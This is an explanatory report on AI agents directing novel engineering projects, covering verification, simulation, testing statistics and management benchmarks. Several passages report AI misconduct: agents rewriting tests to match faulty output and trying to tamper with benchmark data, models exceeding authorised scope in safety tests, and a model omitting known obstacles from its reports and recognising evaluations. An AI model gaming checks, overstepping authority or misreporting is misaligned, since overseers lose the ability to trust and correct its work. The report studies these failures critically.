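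Performance depends greatly on the task. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested Astra 2,100 times on another simulated benchmark, RoboDojo. Its average success rate was only 22.48%, although that was higher than the rate for any of the 40 publicly listed systems. According to Understanding Robots, Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and struggled with tasks that needed precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. Assembling a prototype mostly requires precision, and another model might have ranked first if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks.

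By late November, a newer version had moved ahead. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Nine models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, while separate software kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, then was tested on unfamiliar versions of the scenes.

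GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts. Its average score, including partial credit, was 71.0 out of 100, compared with 57.5 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 46.1 for the original GPT-6 Astra. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but they struggled when they had to pick something up. No model got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total. In every successful attempt to move a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

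Better control software can make a large difference without a better model. Laurente-Ticong also reports on a Robocurve experiment in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, in a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then used OpenAI's Codex to develop controls that let Astra change the speed of the arms and send several commands at once. With these, it succeeded in all ten attempts, in a median of four minutes, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164 to $13 per attempt. Ten attempts with each set of controls is a small sample, but the savings in time and money were large.

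Practice in simulation can also save time on a real robot. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), giving Astra records of successful simulated attempts cut its average time to press an elevator button with a real robot by 49.9%. Giving it the simulator's description of the robot's body cut that time by 53.0%. These figures come from only 12 real trials, and pressing a button involves little of the friction and contact that make simulations unreliable. Understanding Robots notes that simulated results transfer least dependably to real robots for complicated handling.

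Most industrial robots follow scripted routines or take commands from a human operator, according to Epoch AI. Scripts work much better for a machine that has been built many times than for a prototype, whose parts may not fit and whose assembly steps nobody has tried. A robot that handles a prototype also has to avoid damaging it. In an Artificial Analysis test of nine models, seven, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke a dish at least once despite being told it was fragile.

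## Verifying a design that has no service record

An engineer who certifies a new model of pump can draw on decades of experience with older pumps. A first-of-its-kind machine has no service record, so whoever directs the project has to rely on proofs, rule checks, simulations and tests. These methods also depend on precedent, some much more than others. AI agents are already good at changing a design until it passes a sound outside check, but they are much less reliable at writing the check, which is a large part of the work when the machine is new.

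### Formal proof

A formal proof shows that a design meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. Suppose a rocket's controller must never open the fuel valve while the igniter is off. A million tests could miss a sequence of commands that breaks this rule, but a proof would show that no such sequence exists. Software checks each step of the proof, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) points out that this takes little computation, however long the proof took to find. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) mentions seL4, the core of an operating system, as a program verified this way. Chip makers also prove that arithmetic circuits are correct, a practice that spread after people discovered in 1994 that Intel's Pentium processor divided some numbers incorrectly.

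Proof depends less on earlier designs than any other method does, but it applies to a mathematical description of the machine. The proof about the valve assumes that the igniter's sensor reads correctly and that the valve closes when commanded. Such assumptions are usually safe for a program on a familiar processor, but someone has to test them for a new engine.

Verified software is rare because people have had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). AI agents are starting to take on this work. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 software projects with a total of 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. The best agent completed 27 projects but proved nothing on the hardest ones. The unsolved projects often involved properties that depend on several parts of a program. The agents tried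 to prove each statement separately when they needed results they could reuse across the project.

Proofs also reveal errors that ordinary tests miss. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications for 500 real software problems and had Claude Opus 4.8 solve them. About a quarter of its solutions that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. The model solved 95% of the problems when given a correct formal specification and 85% without one.

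### Rule checks

Most engineering designs have to satisfy written codes. A Chinese standard for steel structures, for example, limits how far a beam may sag. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models meet such codes on 44 beams, trusses and frames. DeepSeek V4's designs complied 56.8% of the time, whether the model answered a single prompt, used tools, or worked as a team of five agents.

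The researchers then connected the agents to a finite-element solver, which divides a structure into small pieces and computes how they deform, and to a program that compares the results with the code. The model can't influence either program. If a beam sags 21% too far, for example, the model receives that figure and the direction of the repair, and it can try up to ten times. Compliance rose to 98.6%, and the designs used about 6% less material. Swapping DeepSeek for Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no detectable difference, though the researchers compared them on only five of the cases.

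The program that guided the repairs also decided whether they had succeeded, so the 98.6% success rate measures how often the designs passed the system's own check. Luo and colleagues had tested the solver on ten standard cases and found errors of at most 3%, which is a reason to trust that check. About six of the 440 runs failed, all of them on frames with an unsuitable layout, which the system couldn't fix because it could only resize the parts. It labelled these designs as failures and left the decision about them to an engineer.

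Design codes summarise experience with ordinary structures, so a new structure may fail in a way that no rule covers. Engineers once treated wind as a steady sideways push, and they designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which opened in Washington State in 1940, to withstand strong steady winds. Four months after it opened, a much weaker wind set its slender deck twisting until it broke. When a code doesn't fit, engineers can still use the reasons behind it. For example, limits on sagging exist partly to keep ceilings from cracking and floors from bouncing, and a designer can check for those problems directly.

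### Simulation in a new regime

A simulation can reveal a failure that no rule covers, provided its equations include the cause. Its output also needs several checks. *Post-Edit Re-Verification in Simulator-Backed Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks separately whether the solver reached a stable answer and whether that answer meets the requirement. Like RocketAgent, it also tracks which results are out of date.

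A third question is whether the simulation matches reality. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has a standard for this, V&V 20, which starts from the difference between the simulated value S and the measured value D:

E = S − D

It compares E with the combined uncertainty of the comparison:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

Here u_num is the numerical uncertainty from dividing the object into finite pieces, u_input is the uncertainty from imperfectly known inputs such as material properties, and u_D is the measurement uncertainty. The error of the model itself probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val.

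Suppose a simulation predicts that an engine wall reaches 720 kelvin, and a sensor measures 700. If the three uncertainties are 4, 12 and 3 kelvin, the combined uncertainty u_val is 13, and the model's error is probably between 7 and 33 kelvin. If the sensor had measured 715, the difference E would be only 5 kelvin, but the uncertainties would be too large to show that the model is accurate to 5 kelvin. An imprecise sensor also makes it easier for an inaccurate model to look acceptable. With a sensor uncertainty of 40 kelvin, u_val is 42, and even a difference of 35 would look acceptable.

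A new regime has no measured value (D), so nobody can compute the comparison error (E). The numerical and input uncertainties are still available, but a prediction reported with only those can look much better supported than it is. V&V 20 applies to conditions where measurements exist and leaves extrapolation to engineering judgement. A simulation that ignored sideways bowing would agree closely with every test of a short steel rod but be useless for a slender one. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of what agents can build, lists calibration beyond the tested regime as a condition for using a simulation model.

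Physical laws apply even to designs for which there are no data, so they can be used to check simulations of those designs. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) describes a "Skeptic" agent that tries to disprove each simulation by testing it against laws the result must obey. A simulation in which an engine creates energy from nothing is wrong under any operating conditions, but conserving energy doesn't guarantee that the simulation predicts the right wall temperature.

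People also have to choose which situations to simulate. In *SimuVerity* (2026), a benchmark that includes a model of a tiltrotor aircraft, experts turn the requirements into tests of normal operation, extreme conditions, injected faults and recovery. For a new machine, experts have to imagine which faults to inject, because they have no record of past faults to draw on as they do for familiar aircraft.

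The position paper *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives wireless communications as an example of a field where expensive real-world tests lead researchers to rely on simulators as proxies. The temptation to do the same will be strong in any project whose prototypes cost millions.

### Why the best simulated design disappoints

An AI system that simulates thousands of designs and chooses the one with the best score tends to pick a design whose performance the simulator overestimates. Suppose 100 fan blades all have a true efficiency of 60%, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest of 100 such errors is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations, or 5 points, so the winning blade appears to be about 65% efficient although it is no better than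 the rest.

| Equally good designs compared | Average inflation of the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

Real designs differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the true efficiencies have a standard deviation τ, the genuine share is, on average,

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With σ and τ both equal to 2, the best of 100 blades scores about 7 points above the average, and half of that lead is real. In a new regime σ is probably larger and nobody knows its value, so the director can't tell how much of the lead is real.

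These figures assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Similar designs often share errors, which reduces the inflation. An error common to every design doesn't affect the choice, but it makes all the predictions wrong. The director needs to check the winning design with a method whose errors have different causes, because running the same simulator again returns the same inflated score. A physical test is usually the best method.

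### Component and full-system tests

Component tests replace assumptions with measurements and are much cheaper than testing the whole machine. But they rely on precedent for the test conditions. An engineer testing a motor for an ordinary fan knows how hot it will get and how many hours it will run. In a new machine, the engineer has to predict these conditions, so a motor can pass its test and then fail in a sealed housing that runs hotter than anyone expected. Component tests also can't reveal faults that arise only when the parts work together.

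A full-system test doesn't require anyone to have thought of every interaction beforehand, because the interactions happen anyway. The difficulty is the number of trials. If a machine fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing 99.9% reliability therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails. For small numbers of trials, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% after ten successes and 95% after one. The single successful test of the plutonium bomb in July 1945 was therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

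The trials also have to resemble real use, because three thousand runs of one prototype in one test hall don't show how other copies will behave in the rain.

Testing the parts separately doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. If a machine has 100 parts and needs all of them, 99.9% reliability for the machine requires about 99.999% for each part, or 300,000 trials per part without a failure. Engineers get around this by loading parts until they break. Suppose 20 brackets break at an average of 150 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 10, and the expected load is 100. If strengths follow a bell curve, only about one bracket in 3.5 million will break at that load. This is far more informative than 20 passes at 100 kilonewtons. But nobody has checked that strengths follow the curve that far from the average, and the estimate doesn't apply if the real load is 140 or if the bracket fails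 from vibration.

Causal understanding can also justify confidence in a design when there have been too few trials to justify it. NASA put astronauts on the third flight of the Saturn V Moon rocket, even though two engines had shut down early on the second flight and another had failed to restart. The flight record alone would have been a poor argument for going ahead, but NASA's engineers had traced the faults and tested the repairs on the ground.

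### False passes and exploited checks

Agents could help most by running many of these checks themselves, so it matters how often they accept a wrong result. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had six models write finite-element programs. The agents could run and test their code before submitting it, but 249 of the 926 submissions were wrong.

The researchers used other language models to classify what had gone wrong with the agents' own checks in those 249 cases, and a case could have several faults:

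- In 73%, the tests covered too few situations. GPT-5.6 Sol tested one program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape.
- In 70%, the agent relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also have.
- In 28.5%, the tests contained the same mistake as the program.
- In 12%, the agent changed the test or its interpretation to fit the result. Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its faulty output.
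- In 6%, the agent edited the program after testing it and submitted the untested version.

The classification may contain some errors, but the examples are familiar from ordinary engineering. The converter agents also reported passes that independent checks overturned. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), a small case study of a working multi-agent system, four of ten claimed fixes failed a mechanical check of the code.

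Agents sometimes try to subvert the check. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* reports that agents found shortcuts while the benchmark was under development, including attempts to alter the temperature data of the manufacturing process. Its developers tightened the rules and now let only the circuit into the sealed environment where the verifier runs. In preliminary runs of the finite-element study, agents looked for the reference solutions outside their workspace, and Hamdi and colleagues had to isolate the agents. This behavior is dangerous even if an agent has no intention to deceive, because an agent searching for a way to pass may well change the temperature data if that is the easiest way.

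A director can guard against bad checks by testing each check on designs whose faults are known. *EngiWorld* (2026) runs its verifiers on reference solutions, on other valid solutions and on deliberately flawed ones. This takes little effort and is very useful, but it shows only that a verifier catches the kinds of fault someone planted.

### A second model as the checker

Another agent can check the work in place of self-checking, but a second copy of the same model is a weak check because it has learned the same misconceptions. If both copies misread a material property in the same way, the second will confirm the wrong stress.

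The gain from adding copies falls quickly as their errors become correlated. If n results have errors with a correlation ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied how often an automatic checker misjudged eight answers that one small model gave to the same question. The correlation was 0.53, so the eight answers were worth about 1.7. At that correlation, even a million answers would be worth fewer than two.

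Using different models helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge.

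Engineering programs written independently also share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote a program for a missile-defence problem and made many of the same mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI agents with different models, harnesses and programming languages. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points, which is often bigger than the smallest circle that contains them, the one they were supposed to find.

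Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But the worst trios failed on 419 inputs, because two or more of their programs had the same fault.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as graders and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%. Errors in judging written work may be more varied than errors in physics. Even so, a checker from another company is better than another copy of the same model.

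Hamdi and colleagues had one agent write a program and another test it. The tester saw the specification and could run the program, but couldn't read its code or the first agent's reasoning, so it was less likely to adopt the same assumptions. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra, the tester, then moved the whole boundary sideways and found that a point inside the object didn't move with it. Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative and corrected it.

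With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, the estimated chance of three correct programs in a row was 89%. It was 69% for Astra and 79% for Fable when each wrote its program in a single pass. This comparison favors the pair because it could run and revise its code. Across both role assignments, the testers approved 16 wrong programs out of 170. A director could therefore use such a tester to find faults, but shouldn't accept its approval as the sign-off for anything dangerous.

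### When the requirement is wrong

Verification checks a design against a written specification, so even a perfect proof won't catch an error in the specification. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Its software was designed to keep the brakes and reverse thrust from working in the air, so it blocked them until it detected signs that the aircraft was on the ground, such as weight on both main wheels. One side touched down about nine seconds before the other, and the software delayed braking as its specification required. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

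AI systems are not yet good at writing specifications. Ma and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 gained nothing from writing its own formal specification, and that only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. The flawed ones usually stated only part of the requirement. One of the tasks was to fix a chart whose frame cut off some of the data. A correct specification requires the frame to contain every point and each side to touch one. Without the second requirement, a frame a thousand times too big would pass.

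*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The paper rates most of the evidence in this field as very uncertain, so the figure could easily change.

Some mistakes in a specification can be detected. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification contradicted itself or that the reference program violated it, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Having several agents build the same thing can also reveal mistakes. In the missile-defence experiment, some programs gave different results from the reference because the specification left open how to measure an angle. A director could use such differences to find sentences that need clarifying.

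None of this catches a requirement that is clear and consistent but wrong. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what people informally want. For the A320, any experienced pilot could have said that aircraft often land on one wheel first in a crosswind, but nobody has experience operating a new kind of machine. People from neighbouring fields may recognise part of the problem, and a language model trained on accident reports from many industries might too, though nobody seems to have tested this. The first person to use a prototype for its real purpose is the most likely to notice the mistake. The director should arrange that trial before freezing the design, while the requirement is still cheap to change.

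## Directing people, suppliers and other agents

The director has to get a workshop to build the prototype and someone to pay for it, and a good plan doesn't guarantee either. AI agents can already run simulated organisations for simulated years, and the best do it better than people new to the task. Directing a real project also takes authority and other people's trust, and current models sometimes exceed their authority or leave problems out of their reports.

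### What direction adds to planning

Dividing the work is the part of direction closest to planning. The director of a fan project decides whether one team designs both the blade and the motor or two teams design them separately and agree on an interface. The director also decides who is good enough for the harder job. Allocating money takes similar judgement, but it continues throughout the project. If the motor turns out to need an expensive magnet, the director may have to take money from the team designing the stand, which will object.

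Negotiating with suppliers is harder when nobody has made the part before. A supplier that quotes a fixed price bears the risk that the part is harder to make than it looks, so it will refuse the job or charge heavily. If the buyer agrees to pay whatever the work costs, the buyer bears that risk and the supplier has less reason to be economical. The director has to judge which arrangement suits the part and needs the power to commit the company to it.

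Whether a project's director hears bad news early depends mostly on trust. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger, warned that cold weather could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch never heard the warning. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off and all seven astronauts died. More intelligent officials would still have needed someone to pass on the warning.

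Settling conflicts between teams requires authority as well as skill. If the blade team needs a wider housing and the housing team has a weight limit, both may be right about their own part. A skilled director might find a compromise, but if there isn't one, the losing team has to accept the director's decision. Being accountable for the result depends even less on skill, because it requires someone who can lose a job, a licence or a lawsuit.

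A company can give an AI system authority by issuing a memo and opening a bank account, but people will take longer to trust it. An AI director might have an advantage in learning about problems because it could read every test report instead of waiting for a summary, but it would still miss anything engineers chose not to write down.

### An AI manager for human teams

Before today's language models existed, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested an AI manager on engineering teams. *Automating Engineering's Ideal Manager* (Brewer, 2021) describes how Josh Gyory first studied human managers who oversaw how a team worked but left the design to the team. He turned their methods into a set of possible interventions, then trained an AI agent to choose among them by analysing what team members did and what they wrote to each other.

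Remote teams had to design drones and delivery routes to maximize profit. For the second of two sessions, the researchers changed the problem to see how well the teams adapted. Humans managed half of the teams and the agent managed the rest. At set intervals, every manager could choose one of the interventions or leave the team alone.

The teams with an AI manager did at least as well as the others, and perhaps slightly better when they had to adapt. The AI manager intervened more often than the human managers but used only some of the available interventions. Some interventions made a team perform worse, and this happened more often under human managers.

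The comparison limited what the human managers could do. They felt constrained by the list and wanted to praise people to raise morale. The agent also had no budget to allocate, no suppliers to deal with and nobody to overrule. The result shows that software could detect fairly well when a team needed a nudge, which is a small part of directing an engineering project.

### Twenty years at a football club

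Simulations give an agent much more responsibility. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in charge of a simulated football club for 20 seasons. The agent buys and sells players, negotiates contracts, invests in facilities and youth training, picks the team, and answers to a board that can fire it. The simulation pauses about 340 to 400 times for decisions. Each pause starts a new conversation, so the agent can keep its plans only by writing them in a notebook.

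Some of the most important facts are hidden from the agent, including a player's true ability and a seller's minimum price. Each scout's estimates have a permanent bias, and the seller's minimum rises when the agent makes an offer that is too low. Wang and colleagues compared 15 models with simple scripts, with six people who had never played before, and with a script that could read all the hidden information.

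| Manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Script with access to hidden information | 95.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, the best model | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4 |
| Best of the six people | 74.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model | 36.9 |
| Script following sensible management rules | 17.1 |
| Script that did nothing | −0.9 |

The models' scores are averages of three runs, while each person played only once. All 15 models reached the end, but the board permanently fired four of the six people. This is impressive, but the people were beginners. The two who finished took only four and ten hours, so managing twenty simulated years is much less work than it sounds.

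The most widespread failure was in negotiation. The script that was given the sellers' minimum prices bought every player with its first offer. The best model needed nine offers per completed purchase. The median model needed 30, and a real supplier would probably have stopped answering long before then. After hundreds of rejections, the models still hadn't learned what sellers would accept, and their low bids kept pushing the price up.

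Many models also left money unspent. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly noted in its notebook that it should spend its spare cash on good players, but it finished a league in which the models competed with one another with about 2.1 billion credits left. Other models kept their notebooks badly. GPT-5.6 Sol kept adding to its notes until the current situation was hard to find among the history, and Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote its notes so completely each season that no long-term plan survived.

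Early results predicted the final ones poorly. In one of the three simulated worlds, DeepSeek V4 Pro led after five years and after ten but finished twelfth. An engineering director who cuts back on testing may also look successful for several years, so anyone who chooses an AI director after a short trial could easily choose the wrong one.

The models' ranking also changed when they competed against each other. Against scripted clubs, the most successful models won the title year after year. In the shared league, ten different models won it at least once, and Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth. Fable 5 still had the best overall score, but the shared league ran only once, so luck may explain much of the ranking below it.

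### Simulated companies and their suppliers

A simple set of rules did badly at the football club but beat every model in *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), in which an agent runs a subscription-software company for 500 simulated days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It has to infer what customers want from cancellations, complaints and social media, while competitors and the economy keep changing.

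Only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 finished with more money than they started with, and not in every run. Most other models struggled to avoid bankruptcy. The models could use the tools correctly but didn't maintain a coherent strategy. Opus 4.8, for example, explored widely at first, became passive once it had a cash reserve, and lost all its customers partway through.

The contrast between the two baselines is a reason to be cautious about any claim that an AI agent beats or loses to a simple program. Someone who understands a simulated market well can write good rules for it, so the rules may contain much of the knowledge that an agent has to discover, but no such rules exist for a project without precedent.

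Other simulations expose different weaknesses. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave agents $200,000, employees to pay and contracts to choose from for a simulated year. Only three of 12 models consistently ended with more money than they started with. A common mistake was running too many jobs at once, which a director with several promising designs could easily repeat. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tests how agents allocate a firm's resources over 11 simulated years. Only 16% of runs survived to the end, and larger models were not reliably better. Both studies date from the spring of 2026, so newer models might do considerably better.

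Supplier negotiations went better in the Qwen Team's *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run online shops for a year. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview earned the most among models whose weights anyone can download, and it gradually bargained down the price of repeated orders. Alibaba made both the model and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing. The suppliers are also unusually simple, because fixed rules decide what each one will accept and a language model only puts the decision into words. This at least prevents an agent from winning with false promises, which Chen and colleagues warn can happen when a language model plays the supplier.

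In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents run the farmers, roasters and retailers in a coffee supply chain, so the suppliers are agents too. They trade for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind, although Astra is much stronger at mathematics and unfamiliar games.

*Business Arena* (2026) explains that making a market simple enough to score, as these simulations do, also removes much of what makes business difficult. The agents never have to develop a product that might be physically impossible, and the simulated employees don't conceal a mistake or resign when an agent moves their budget to another team.

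### A real shop

Real trials have been smaller, with worse results. In 2025 Anthropic's Project Vend had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, set prices and asked people from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the trial, to restock the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to customers who talked it into them, and for a time told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

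Anthropic then tried newer models with better tools and made the agent follow set procedures, such as checking costs before it quoted a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. This helped less, because the second agent approved far more requests for generous treatment than it refused. Both agents ran on Claude, so they may well have shared a weakness for pleasing customers.

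Running an office shop is very different from running an engineering programme, but people bargained with Claude, joked with it and tried to trick it, as people on a real project might. Its skill at finding products didn't protect it from them.

### How groups of agents are organised

An AI director could also delegate to other agents. In one common arrangement, a planner gives jobs to workers and combines their results. In another, peers share information and divide the work among themselves. Either arrangement can include a separate supervisor that checks the work but doesn't produce any.

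Communication costs grow quickly among peers. Suppose a job takes one agent W hours and can be divided perfectly among n agents, and each agent needs c hours to read what each of the others has done. The job then takes

T = W/n + c(n − 1)

If W is 100 and c is 1, five agents need 24 hours, ten need 19, and 20 need 24 again. The best number is √(W/c), which is ten here. Those ten agents spend a total of 90 hours reading. A planner with ten workers needs only ten hours to read their reports, but the workers have to wait for it, so the job takes 20 hours. This arrangement takes far less reading and is almost as fast, but a worker learns about another worker's problem only if the planner recognises that it matters and passes it on.

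The evidence suggests that whether extra agents help depends heavily on the task. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own test of research questions, which helpers can investigate separately. Such systems used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Google and MIT, compared single agents with several kinds of team on equal budgets. A planner with workers did about 80% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

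Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. This fits Luo and colleagues' results on structural designs, where a team of five agents did no better than a single prompt.

For a first-of-its-kind project, this suggests using separate agents to pursue rival designs or look for different kinds of fault. Splitting up a tightly connected design is riskier, because every division creates another interface. A supervisor is most useful when it has evidence or knowledge that the workers lack. In Yoshioka's converter experiment, the supervising agent rejected a false pass because it considered what a real chip could do, whereas Project Vend's chief executive mostly repeated its subordinate's mistakes.

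### Staying within authority

An agent that directs a project has limited authority. Suppose a company lets it place orders of up to $5,000 without approval. If the agent splits a $12,000 order into three, it obeys the wording of the rule but makes a decision reserved for someone else. The company can enforce the limit only if the agent accurately reports what it did.

Tests of whether models respect such limits have given conflicting results. In OpenAI's test, which gives a model a very hard or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The UK government's AI Security Institute found the opposite in simulated cybersecurity work. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra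 sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for example because it believed the action was harmless.

The 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and Astra may have detected that nothing in them was real. But a perfect score on one test of scope doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. Groups of agents can also break rules together. OpenAI has said more than 1,000 of its agents were involved in an incident that targeted Hugging Face.

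OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The company planned to investigate the cause and reward correct behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently resumed training its most capable models after a pause, with their internet access cut off.

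GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't seem to have solved the reporting problem. OpenAI's safety evaluation, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that it behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is a serious fault in a director, because if an agent reports that a housing is finished but doesn't mention that the supplier used a different alloy, other teams will build on a false assumption. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its good results are weaker evidence of how it behaves at work.

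Pressure to meet targets could make inaccurate reporting worse. Sugiura and colleagues note that performance targets are a common cause of accounting fraud in human firms, and an engineering director always has a budget and a deadline.

Search Engine Journal reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that OpenAI advises developers to have GPT-6.2 make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should ask if the scope changes greatly, if it is stuck, if a decision belongs to the user, or before it does anything irreversible. These would be good rules for a human deputy too, but they are harder to apply in a project without precedent because it isn't always clear which decisions are reversible. For example, the alloy chosen for one test piece is easy to change at first, but hard to change once three other teams have designed their parts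 around it.

### Who is responsible for the sign-off

The law places responsibility for engineering decisions on people and companies. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer must seal the plans for most large buildings and public works. The states license individuals, so an AI system can't hold a licence. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which roughly means directing it or supervising it closely. An engineer who sealed AI-generated drawings without reviewing them would break the rules even if the drawings were correct.

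The collapse of two walkways in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 shows how far this responsibility extends. The original design hung both walkways from the same steel rods. The steel supplier proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which was easier to build but doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved the supplier's drawings without calculating the effect. The walkways fell during a dance, killing 114 people. The firm's engineers argued that the supplier was responsible for the connections, but Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers in charge.

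Many products need no engineer's seal, because most states exempt engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products. The manufacturer is liable for defects, and regulators must approve some machines, such as passenger aircraft, before they go on sale. A company can't escape liability by blaming its software. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and made the airline compensate the passenger. The developer of an AI system may also share some liability. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, explicitly treat software as a product.

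An AI system could direct most of a project's daily work while a person or company remained responsible for the outcome. The engineer who signs off on the design would need enough time and knowledge to disagree with the system, and a first-of-its-kind design takes longer to review because there are no earlier designs to compare it with. If the system produces changes faster than the engineer can understand them, the engineer has to slow the system down or sign without knowing whether the design is safe.

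## Projects that AI systems have carried from specification to product

By late 2026, AI systems had designed a voice-controlled gadget, several processors and a computer with hundreds of parts, and some of these designs had become working hardware. How much each demonstration proves depends on how novel the design was, who set the requirements, who checked the result, whether anyone built it, and how often people intervened. These factors differ a lot between projects. The products that people have built and switched on so far closely resemble earlier ones, and the most original design exists only in simulation.

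### OpenAI's voice device

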